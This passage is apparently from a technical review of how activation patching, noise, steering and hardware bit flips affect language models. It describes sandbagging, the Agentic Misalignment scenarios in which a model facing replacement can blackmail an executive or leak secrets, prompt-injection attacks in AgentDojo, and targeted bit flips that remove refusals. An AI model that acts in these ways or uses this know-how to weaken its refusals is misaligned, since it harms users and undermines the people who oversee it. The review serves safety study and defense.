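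Noise may also break the mechanism under study. Three heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. On normal sentences they give an average of 58% of their attention to "Mary", but with noise they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, though they call their evidence tentative. They recommend replacing tokens and measuring the logit difference. They don't conclude that results from noise are false, and for some arithmetic tasks the peak was sharper with replaced tokens. The case for middle-layer perceptrons is now weaker, especially the claim that a narrow range of layers is responsible.

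### Later layers compensate for a missing component

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a component usually lowers the right answer's score by less than the component adds to it. The score should fall by at least that amount, and by more if later layers also depend on the component. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

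In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted this token was missing. For layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If such a layer normally adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, removing it therefore lowers the logit by only about 0.3.

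Single attention heads show the same effect on ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define the compensation as

compensation = change in logit − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose above its original level. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from the final normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. For the same reason, replacing a head's output with zeros could raise the logit of the right answer. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that the whole effect had one clear explanation.

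Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that nothing new switches on when a component fails, because the components that seem to compensate were already opposing it in the healthy model. To test this, they weakened a signal by degrees instead of deleting it. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they located one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They set these neurons to a series of "doses", where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contributions of later components followed a straight line:

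contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the verdict at full dose and opposes it less as the dose falls. The researchers fitted the lines to three doses and then tested them on two more, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

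This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only when the signal is gone. It does not prove that the response is exactly linear, because the extra doses lay inside the range already fitted. The task was also narrow, and the researchers had chosen the 81 components for their influence on words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights in a whole model may be quite different. In their tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two groups removed different things and measured different outputs.

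The disagreement matters for hardware errors because a backup that responds only to a missing signal would do little about a signal that is slightly wrong, whereas a counterweight would offset part of any moderate error in the signal it opposes. Huang and colleagues had proposed that later blocks repair bit-flip errors, and counterweights are one way this could happen. But the response flattened out at doses beyond −1, and Ahmad and colleagues tested no doses beyond −7, while a flip in the top exponent bit can push a value thousands of times further.

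*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tests something closer to an ordinary numerical error. The researchers rounded the weights of selected attention heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept working but contributed less, and the rest of the model partly compensated. This still differs from a single bit flip because rounding changes many weights slightly.

Compensation also makes backups hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. When the three main heads for the task were removed first and the rest were ranked by how much their importance grew, the figure rose to 94%. Removing or corrupting one component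 at a time can therefore miss both the main component, because others compensate for it, and its backups, because they make little difference while the main component works.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A model can spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers often look for a direction in the activations instead of a whole component. They then copy only the part of the activation along that direction. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the direction until copying along it changes the output as intended.

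Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed without finding anything the model normally uses. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input *x*. It has three hidden values:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output, because *h*₁ does not affect the output and *h*₂ is always zero. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally raises *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the expected answer through *h*₂, which the network never uses on real inputs.

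A similar case occurred in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. A direction in the layer 8 perceptron seemed to represent which name came first, and copying along it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. But copying the perceptron's whole activation had a slightly negative effect (−8%), and removing the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores reduced the 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same correction only reduced the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, so that direction probably does carry the information.

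Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test would reject the correct answer in the small network. Copying *h*₃ from the input of 5 gives 5, but they get only 1.8 after removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output.

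That figure depends on how Wu and colleagues scaled the direction. The vector that remains after the removal is shorter than 1, and they used it at that length. Copying along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which makes the output 5 again, so the test does not reject *h*₃. But the misleading direction also gives 5. Because the network has only one output, both directions are reduced to the same line, (0, 2, 1), and the test cannot distinguish them. In GPT-2, where the perceptron has hundreds of outputs, the test can give different results for different directions, as it did for the perceptron and the residual stream.

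Wu and colleagues' other objection is stronger. The patch along the misleading direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. The result for the whole perceptron seems the most informative. If copying everything in the perceptron does not help but copying one direction does, the patch has created a combination of values that neither prompt produces. Such a patch shows a way to influence the model, but it is poor evidence for how the model normally does the task.

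*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of patching produce activations outside the model's normal range. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also turn on pathways that are otherwise inactive.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test to distinguish the two cases. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether a patch had relied on them. They ran about 1.4 million patches and related interventions. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they used distributed alignment search to look for a direction while the pathways were present. The hidden pathways supplied more than half of the result in 81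 to 100% of the search's successes, except for a type of pathway that kept every neuron within its normal range.

Checking whether the patched activation looked normal did not help identify patches that relied on hidden pathways. In the pronoun task, these patches tended to be closer to normal activations than the other successful patches. Restricting later neurons to their normal ranges and seeing whether the effect survived worked better, but this check was unreliable when the hidden pathway kept every neuron within its range.

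Liu and Chen planted these pathways, so the high percentages show that an automatic search will exploit hidden pathways that exist, but not how common they are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers barred the search from using the direction most likely to be genuine. The search still found successful patches in a grammar task, and about 30% of those depended on neurons outside their normal range. The check has trouble detecting some kinds of pathways, so the low figures may be underestimates.

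### Patching newer models

Most results about the method itself come from small or old models, and patching can behave differently in larger ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied rhyme in six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, the first line ended in "grief", and the researchers inserted an activation from a version of the line that ended in "pain". The model continued with "as though the sky had lost its rain".

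Patching the last word of the first line had little clear effect in the two smallest models. The peak effect was 0.48 at 4 billion parameters and 0.74 at 32 billion. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% intervals (0.25 to 0.72 and 0.55 to 0.93) overlap, so the rise from 4 to 32 billion is less certain than the difference between small and large models. Patching the line break had no measurable effect at any size.

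*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used stricter controls. The researchers copied activations in both directions in three small recent models, including Qwen3-4B. They chose the layers using 128 questions and tested them on 512 others, so that they would not pick a location just because it happened to do well in the final test. They also disturbed the same activations with random changes of equal size and subtracted that effect from the effect of patching. If a random change has as much effect as a patch, the location is sensitive to disturbance in general, and the patch is no evidence that the location carries the information in question.

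### Patching compared with fault injection

| | Activation patching | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which value carries a particular behaviour? | How often does a physically plausible error do damage? |
| Disturbance | Usually a whole vector, or its part along one direction | Usually one or two bits of one number |
| Realism | The model can produce the copied value, but perhaps not together with the rest of the run | The change imitates a hardware fault, and may produce a value the model never would |
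| Sampling | Selected pairs of prompts, with each location tested in turn | Ordinary test questions, with locations and bits chosen at random |
| Outcome | Average change in a score such as the logit difference | Share of wrong outputs, or lost accuracy |

A patch changes a vector much more than most bit flips do, but much less than the most harmful ones. Replacing a vector with another of equal length gives a relative change R of at most 2. In a float16 vector of 3,072 numbers, where one is 0.5 and the rest are about 1 in size, flipping the top exponent bit of the 0.5 gives an R of about 590, while flipping any other bit of that number gives less than 0.02.

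The choice of questions matters just as much. Patching works best when the model clearly prefers the right answer, so researchers often discard questions where it doesn't. Ahmad and colleagues kept only pairs that the model answered correctly, and Liu and Chen also required a logit difference of more than 1 in the right direction. But in Yamamoto and Matsuura's study of bit flips in the KV cache, almost all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a fault. Selecting questions in the usual way for patching would remove many of those on which a hardware fault is most likely to matter.

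The two methods can also give different results for the same error. In the Paris example, an error that lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2 moves the model a quarter of the way towards the Colosseum result. A patching experiment would record that as a clear effect. In a fault-injection experiment where the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, the answer is still "Paris", so the error counts as masked.

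A restored share of 0.75 therefore can't be used as a failure rate. It doesn't measure how often hardware corrupts that activation, or whether a typical corruption would push it towards "Rome" or in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. A high failure rate also isn't evidence of what a component does. The output of the down-projection is fragile in several models, but that may be because large errors there go straight into the residual stream, regardless of what information the component carries.

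Patching can imitate a mistaken belief more closely than a bit flip can. Copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run can make the model answer as if the tower were in Rome. The imitation is imperfect because the other activations still represent the tower as being in Paris, and later layers may partly compensate for the change. If the model had formed the mistaken belief by itself, more of its activations would probably be consistent with it, so a single patch could understate the belief's effect.

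## How disturbed activations change refusals and other safety behaviour

Most of the injection experiments described so far measured whether a model still gives correct answers. A model could pass such a test yet no longer refuse dangerous requests, so some researchers have disturbed activations and counted harmful replies instead. They mostly used random noise or activation steering rather than bit flips. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs.

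### Does noise damage refusals before reasoning?

Shahani and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to a model's activations raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%, while reasoning stayed largely intact. The 27% could mean a relative increase, which would take a starting rate of 10% to 12.7%, or an increase of 27 percentage points, which would take it to 37%.

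Written reasoning can survive noise partly because of the masking described earlier, in which picking a token removes any error that doesn't change which token is picked. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a test that added noise just before each token was chosen. Accuracy stayed flat at low noise levels, then dropped sharply as noise increased. When a model reasoned in its hidden activations without writing tokens, accuracy began to fall at the lowest noise levels.

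A refusal passes through the same filter, since it too begins with a choice of token. Suppose that "I can't" leads "Sure" by *m* in the logits, and that noise adds a random error with standard deviation *s* to this lead. The probability that the noise reverses the choice is

P(reversal) = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Here are the results for two invented leads:

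| Noise *s* | Lead of 2 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% |

If refusals typically had a lead of 2 and steps in a calculation a lead of 4, some noise levels would make refusals fail while the arithmetic still worked. Safety behaviour would look more fragile, but only because its leads were smaller.

Some refusals have small leads even in healthy models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting for how randomly the program picks tokens). Between 18 and 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and an answer in others. The share of harmful replies could be much lower, because a prompt counts as unstable even if it is answered only once in 20 runs. If every unstable prompt were like that,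 28% of prompts would mean only 1.4% of replies. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that bit flips in the cache did harm almost only on questions that the healthy model sometimes gets wrong, so unstable refusals are probably the first to fail.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that disturbing activations in random directions raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%, depending on the model and prompt. In one reported case, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%, which suggests that refusals are more fragile than knowledge.

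That comparison is biased, however, because harmful compliance started at 0% and could only rise, while answers to knowledge questions can change in both directions. Suppose a model scores 68%, and a disturbance makes 3% of its right answers wrong and 4% of its wrong answers right. It loses 2.04 points and gains 1.28, so its score falls by only 0.76 points. A fairer test would compare the share of refusals lost with the share of right answers lost under the same disturbance. On current evidence, refusals can fail while general ability looks intact, but it is unclear how much more fragile refusals are.

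### Side effects of steering for harmless purposes

Developers can use steering to change a model's style or behaviour without retraining it:

new activation = activation + strength × steering vector

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two harmless uses of steering, stopping models from refusing innocent requests and making them write valid JSON. They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it 400 directly worded harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models.

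Both kinds of steering made all three models answer more of these requests. Llama-3 answered 38.5% with compliance steering, up from 2%, and Llama-2 answered 11.5% with JSON steering, up from 0%. The benefits were sometimes small by comparison. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% in Llama-3, though from 18% to 1% in Gemma. JSON steering raised Llama-2's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

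The JSON result is better evidence of a side effect than the compliance result, because the JSON vector has no obvious link to refusals. Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, so it pushes against refusing by design, even though all the instructions they used were harmless.

Steering can also strengthen refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Most strikingly, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised its rate of harmful replies from 4% to 42%. But most changes with direct requests were below 15 percentage points, and in a later test the average change for this model was 3.3 points in either direction.

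Steering towards either coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made the models answer fewer harmful requests. The latter also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A lower rate of harmful replies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Disturbed activations can change other safety behaviours besides refusals. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark published in 2026, covers nine areas of safety in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Steering aimed at hallucination also shifted political views, by up to 21% to the right or 19% to the left depending on the model. Steering aimed at refusals often worsened judgements about commonsense morality, by up to 26%. These figures are the largest effects and don't show what usually happens.

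### First tokens and the refusal direction

Xiong and colleagues think steering weakens refusals by changing the first few tokens of a reply. If it makes an opening such as "Sorry" less likely, the model may begin with a helpful phrase or a JSON bracket and then go on to comply. To test this, they gave steered and unsteered models the same harmful replies, written by another model, and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens.

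The early difference supports their explanation. The small difference later is less informative, because by then both models' contexts contain the start of a harmful reply, which they are likely to continue. The test does not show whether steering also makes a model less likely to stop partway through a harmful reply and refuse.

Another explanation concerns the geometry of the activations. According to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusals in many chat models. Researchers estimate this "refusal direction" from the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The name may be too specific, because later work found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether they will refuse it.

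Cosine similarity measures how closely a steering vector aligns with the refusal direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Adding a steering vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.3 moves the activation 3 units backwards along the refusal direction.

Li and colleagues tested how well each vector's overlap predicted its effect on harmful replies. Overlap explained 85 to 91% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of their six models, but only 2% in the smallest. They used requests with a simple jailbreak, meaning wording intended to trick the model into answering, because the effects were clearest there. The correlation and p-value reported for the smallest model imply only about nine vectors, so the pattern is convincing mainly because it recurs in five models.

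Li and colleagues then subtracted the overlapping part from each vector and steered with the rest. The damage shrank by only 15 to 25% in those five models, although most of it should have disappeared if the overlap itself were the cause. They suggest that refusals depend on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

Korznikov and colleagues reject the overlap explanation for their own experiments, where vectors for harmless concepts weakened refusals despite having almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Random vectors also have little overlap with it, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. So overlap seems to be a good predictor for vectors for personality traits and opinions, but it can't be the only way a disturbance weakens refusals.

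### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use optimisation to find the direction to subtract. They aim to preserve refusals of harmful requests, with the constraints that the vector must keep its intended effect and must not cause new refusals of harmless requests.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over direct requests and six types of jailbreak:

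| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

For direct requests alone, the original vectors raised the rates by only 0.6, 1.4 and 8.0 points respectively, so jailbreaks account for most of the increase in the table. Some cases were much worse than the averages. In the worst combination of trait and attack, the steered Llama model answered 51.2% of requests. Removing the learned direction lowered the worst case to 8.3%.

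The correction had modest drawbacks. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-14B towards a trait, the corrected vector kept only about 75% of the original effect. In the other two models, the average effect was slightly stronger than before. Refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vector, but never exceeded the unsteered model's rate by more than 3.2 points. On ordinary requests, the largest increase in refusals was half a point.

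Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable, but their method reduces the side effect partly by making the model more inclined to refuse. In both Qwen models, the corrected vector reduced harmful replies to below the level without steering. Removing a harmful part should only bring the rate back to that level, so the rest of the vector must itself strengthen refusals. Their procedure favours vectors that do this. When they dropped the constraint on false refusals in a test on the Llama model, refusals of harmless requests rose by 13.2 points, and without either constraint they rose by 50.4.

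### Random faults and the worst case

A few deliberately chosen bit flips can remove a model's refusals, as Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) note in *LM-Fix*, which proposes a way to detect and repair flipped bits.

The average effect of random faults puts no upper limit on the effect of deliberately chosen ones. Suppose, for illustration, that any one of ten particular bits could remove the refusals of a model with 128 billion bits. A random flip would hit one of them once in 12.8 billion attempts on average. An experiment with 13 million injections, as many as Sun and colleagues made, would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one. If several bits had to flip together, the chance would be far smaller. The experimenter could correctly report that random flips almost never affect refusals, which would help in assessing the risk from particle strikes but not from an attacker who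 chooses the bits.

The opposite inference fails too, since an attack that always works doesn't show that accidental faults are likely to have the same effect.

Defective hardware falls between these cases because nobody chooses its errors, but they are not spread evenly over the model. Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined got the same computation wrong every time. If refusals depended on that computation, the defect could affect them in many conversations. An average over random fault locations would then understate the harm from that GPU, even if it were accurate for the whole fleet.

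Random noise can also make a model safer. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) proposes defending against jailbreaks by adding noise to the embeddings and aggregating the results for each output token. Some jailbreaks rely on text that an attacker has tuned closely to the undisturbed model, and noise may make that text less effective. Whether noise makes a model safer therefore depends on whether it disrupts the attack more than the refusal.

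### From steering experiments to hardware faults

The steering studies used other language models to judge thousands of replies. Xiong and colleagues used a specially trained Llama-2-13B, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Korznikov and colleagues used Qwen3-8B. People who checked Qwen3-8B's "harmful" verdicts agreed with 94% of them, but this figure does not account for harmful replies that the judge missed. False alarms also matter more when harm is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 200, it adds about half a percentage point to the result, which is negligible in a reported rate of 38.5% but half of a reported rate of 1%.

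Incoherent replies are also hard to classify. Korznikov and colleagues count them as safe, which makes sense if the question is whether someone could use a reply to do harm. But then a disturbance strong enough to destroy the model's ability to write will appear to restore safety. In a fault-injection experiment, the same replies would be failures. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by having their judge put incomprehensible replies in a separate category.

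The biggest obstacle is that these disturbances are unlike a bit flip. Suppose an experimenter adds noise to the attention and perceptron outputs in all 32 blocks of a model, where each output is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Over a 200-token answer, the noise changes about 52 million numbers, most of them moderately. A computation fault directly changes one number, once. Steering also differs from such a fault because it acts on token after token.

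A corrupted weight is more like steering because it changes the same entry in every token's output vector, so the error stays along one direction, though its size and sign vary. That direction isn't chosen for its meaning, so the results for random directions are probably a better guide to weight faults than the results for JSON steering, but only for weight errors large enough to matter. Refusals rarely failed in the cache experiment described earlier, which used actual bit flips, but those refusals came from an instruction in the prompt rather than from safety training.

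### Noise as a diagnostic

If noise can disrupt a refusal without damaging the model's abilities, it might also reveal hidden abilities. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, where sandbagging means deliberately doing badly in a test. Noise should rarely improve an honest model's score by much, but it might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it damages the underlying ability.

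The researchers instructed five models to answer multiple-choice questions badly, then added Gaussian noise to all their weights. They raised the noise in 100 small steps and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. For each model and test they calculated

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Across all 15 combinations of model and test, the ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.29 when the model was sandbagging and from 1.00 to 1.07 when the same model was under normal instructions. The ratios under normal instructions probably exceed 1 because each uses the best of about 500 noisy results, some of which will be high by luck.

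A high ratio can result from guessing rather than hidden knowledge. Each question had four options, so guessing scores 25%. Phi-3-medium, the model with the ratio of 10.29, must have scored below 10% without noise, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Noise that only made it guess would have multiplied its score by more than 2.5. A score that far below chance already shows that the model can recognise the right answers. The method would be more useful for a model that deliberately underperforms but still scores above chance, because guessing would then lower its score.

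Tice and colleagues also tested one model fine-tuned to hide its knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Its ratio was 2.737, but they measured it only once. They give the same figure for Llama-3.1-70B on a different test, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. They caution that sandbagging that arises during a model's main training might be harder to disrupt, and that abilities needed for difficult maths or programming might break down as easily as the sandbagging.

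*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a successful replication on models instructed to underperform, using random add-on matrices instead of independent noise in each weight. This supports the method in the easier case, instructed underperformance. For models trained to underperform, the researchers also measured the ratio after unlocking the same models with the password, which is a useful control.

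Models may also be able to recognise when someone disturbs their activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested this by adding noise to the activations of particular sentences in a prompt, or setting random values to zero, and asking models two-choice questions about the disturbance. A model with this ability might in principle behave differently during a noise test, though deciding to keep sandbagging would take much more than recognising noise.

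Noise can create effects as well as uncover them. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to GPT-2 small's input vectors, one attention head in the first layer seemed to work against the right answer. The effect disappeared when they replaced tokens instead. So behaviour that appears only under noise, including a harmful reply, isn't necessarily something the undisturbed model was suppressing. Correct answers at a rate well above chance are much harder to explain as a product of the noise, because random noise is very unlikely to supply knowledge that the model lacks.

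## What happens when the faulty model is an agent

An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. An action may change a bank account or move a robot arm, so an error can persist outside the model as well as in its text, cache or weights. Reading the result also gives the agent a chance to find its mistake.

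If a fault hits the agent that pays suppliers, four things can happen:

- The agent corrects the error. For example, it leaves out the currency, the payment software rejects the order, and the agent reads the error message and sends a proper one.
- It spends more computation, perhaps by reading the invoice again.
- It stops, because the model writes gibberish that the software cannot execute.
- It carries out a well-formed but wrong action, such as paying $7,200.

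Whether an agent corrects an error depends on the feedback it gets. A rejected order changes nothing and produces an error message, but a mistaken $7,200 payment produces a confirmation, and the money may be hard to get back even if the agent notices later.

Rubey and colleagues analyzed 6,814 runs of language-model agents on 218 tasks, comparing more than 2,400 fault-free runs with more than 4,300 faulty ones. In each faulty run, they flipped two random bits of one weight, since error-correcting memory usually repairs a single flip. The weight stayed wrong for the whole task, so the agent had to correct any mistakes with the same damaged model that had made them. They mainly tested Qwen3.6-27B, but also Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

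### Three tests, one of them with a loop

The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices. The model reads a list of the devices and turns an instruction into commands for them. Some instructions mention a device that doesn't exist, and the model should then return an error message. An instruction can involve up to ten devices, and the answer counts as a success only if every command is right.

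AgentDojo gives the agent tools, such as e-mail, and a task, such as sending meeting notes to the user's boss. An attacker plants an instruction, for example to forward private messages, in something the agent reads during the task. This is called prompt injection. The benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it obeys the attacker.

Rubey and colleagues used the Inspect Evals version of *Agentic Misalignment*, in which the model plays an assistant at a fictional company. In a typical variant, the model reads e-mails showing that the company plans to replace it and that its goals conflict with the company's. Depending on the scenario, it can blackmail an executive, leak confidential information or prevent somebody's rescue from a fire. Another language model grades the model's reply.

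Only AgentDojo lets the agent act, see the result and act again. In the other two, the model answers once, so all the evidence about recovery comes from AgentDojo.

### Recovery from malformed tool calls

Rubey and colleagues looked for two kinds of visible error in the AgentDojo runs: malformed tool calls, which are commands the software cannot execute, and "token storms", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. The recovery columns show how often the agent still completed the user's task.

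| Model | Malformed calls | Recovery | Token storms | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some noticed that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's description, found the mismatch and rewrote the call.

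The recovery rates are low partly because the tasks are hard. Without faults, Qwen3.6 completed 56.0% of the tasks and Granite 32.0%, so an agent that repaired every malformed call would still fail many tasks. Qwen3.6's recovery rate of 24.4% is a little under half of its normal success rate.

The paper describes the malformed-call percentages once as shares of runs and once as shares of all tool calls. The second description fits better. If 61.4% of Qwen3.8's runs had contained a malformed call and 25.9% of those had succeeded, its overall success rate could not have exceeded

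0.614 × 0.259 + 0.386 = 0.545

even if every other run had succeeded. Yet Qwen3.8 completed 57.0% of its tasks with faults.

It also completed only 51.0% without the faults, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for its malformed calls. The healthy model probably writes many malformed calls too, but Rubey and colleagues don't report how many. Their figures show that agents can repair malformed calls while running on a damaged model, but not how often they repair the malformed calls that the damage causes.

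### Token storms and the cost of faults

No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because of how the test is run. AgentDojo's software treats a turn without a valid action as a lack of progress and ends the run. Other software might let the agent try again, though the damaged weight could cause another storm.

The storms increased the number of tokens generated. On HomeBench, faults raised Qwen3.6's average output from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run, an increase of 51.3%. Output rose by 31.7% on Agentic Misalignment and by 5.6% on AgentDojo, where ending runs early also reduced the number of turns by 5.1%. Across all three benchmarks, output rose by 38.0%.

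In Rubey and colleagues' breakdown, 96% of the additional tokens came from a few runs with token storms, in which the agents collapsed completely and never recovered. Everything else, including recovery, increased token use by about 1.5%. This contradicts their claim that the additional tokens were spent on recovery.

### Well-formed but wrong actions

Some faults left the model fluent and its commands valid but made the content wrong. Rubey and colleagues show one example from each benchmark: a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction, and a warning sent to the wrong recipient. Software that checks only the format of commands would accept all three.

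They do not count these fluent mistakes, but HomeBench gives a rough upper limit. Faults lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy there by 4.2 points, from 75.6% to 71.4%. That loss includes token storms and malformed answers, so fluent mistakes can have increased by at most about four runs in 100. The loss is probably not due to chance, because HomeBench supplied most of the runs. With 2,000 runs with faults and 2,000 without, for example, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.7 points.

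A single example cannot show that the fault caused the mistake, since agents without faults also misread numbers. Showing this would require repeating the same task many times with and without the same fault. Chance can produce misleading differences, as the largest changes in AgentDojo task success show. Faults appeared to lower task success by 3.7 points in Qwen3.6 and 3.6 points in Granite, but to raise it by 6.0 points in Qwen3.8. The fault-free scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 runs each. A score near 50% from 100 runs has a margin of error of about ten points.

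### Obeying planted instructions

On average, faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed the attacker in AgentDojo:

| Model | Successful attacks without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |

These figures cover only pairs of healthy and faulty runs in which the agent completed the user's task and encountered the planted instruction. This restriction avoids counting a run as safe just because the agent broke down. It also excludes any run in which a fault made the agent abandon the user's task and follow the attacker instead, which would be among the worst outcomes.

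Rubey and colleagues then ran Qwen3.6 on all the AgentDojo samples with one fault that had made it obey a planted instruction. Successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while task success went from 56% to 58%, so an operator monitoring only task success would not have noticed the problem.

Whether 12 points could be chance depends on how many samples changed outcome in either direction. When the same *n* samples run twice, chance alone rarely produces a difference larger than

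margin = 1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the share of samples whose outcome changed. The whole-number percentages again suggest 100 samples. In that case, the rise exceeds the margin if fewer than 38 samples changed, but Rubey and colleagues do not report how many did. If the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated, the p-value is about 0.08, so the overall rise is suggestive rather than firm.

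The result for the samples set in Slack, a workplace chat program, is harder to dismiss. The attack success rate in this group rose from 57% to 92%. If the group made up about a third of the samples, or around 30, it accounts for nearly the whole increase, and chance would very rarely produce a 35-point rise in a group that size. AgentDojo has too few such groups for selective reporting to explain so large a jump, though the researchers may have singled out Slack because its result stood out.

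They also chose the fault because it had already caused a failure. This barely inflates the 43%, since only one of the samples influenced the choice, but it means the result does not show how common such faults are. The averages cannot show this either. If one fault in 100 raised the attack rate by 12 points and the others had no effect, the average would rise by only 0.12 points, less than any of the differences in the table.

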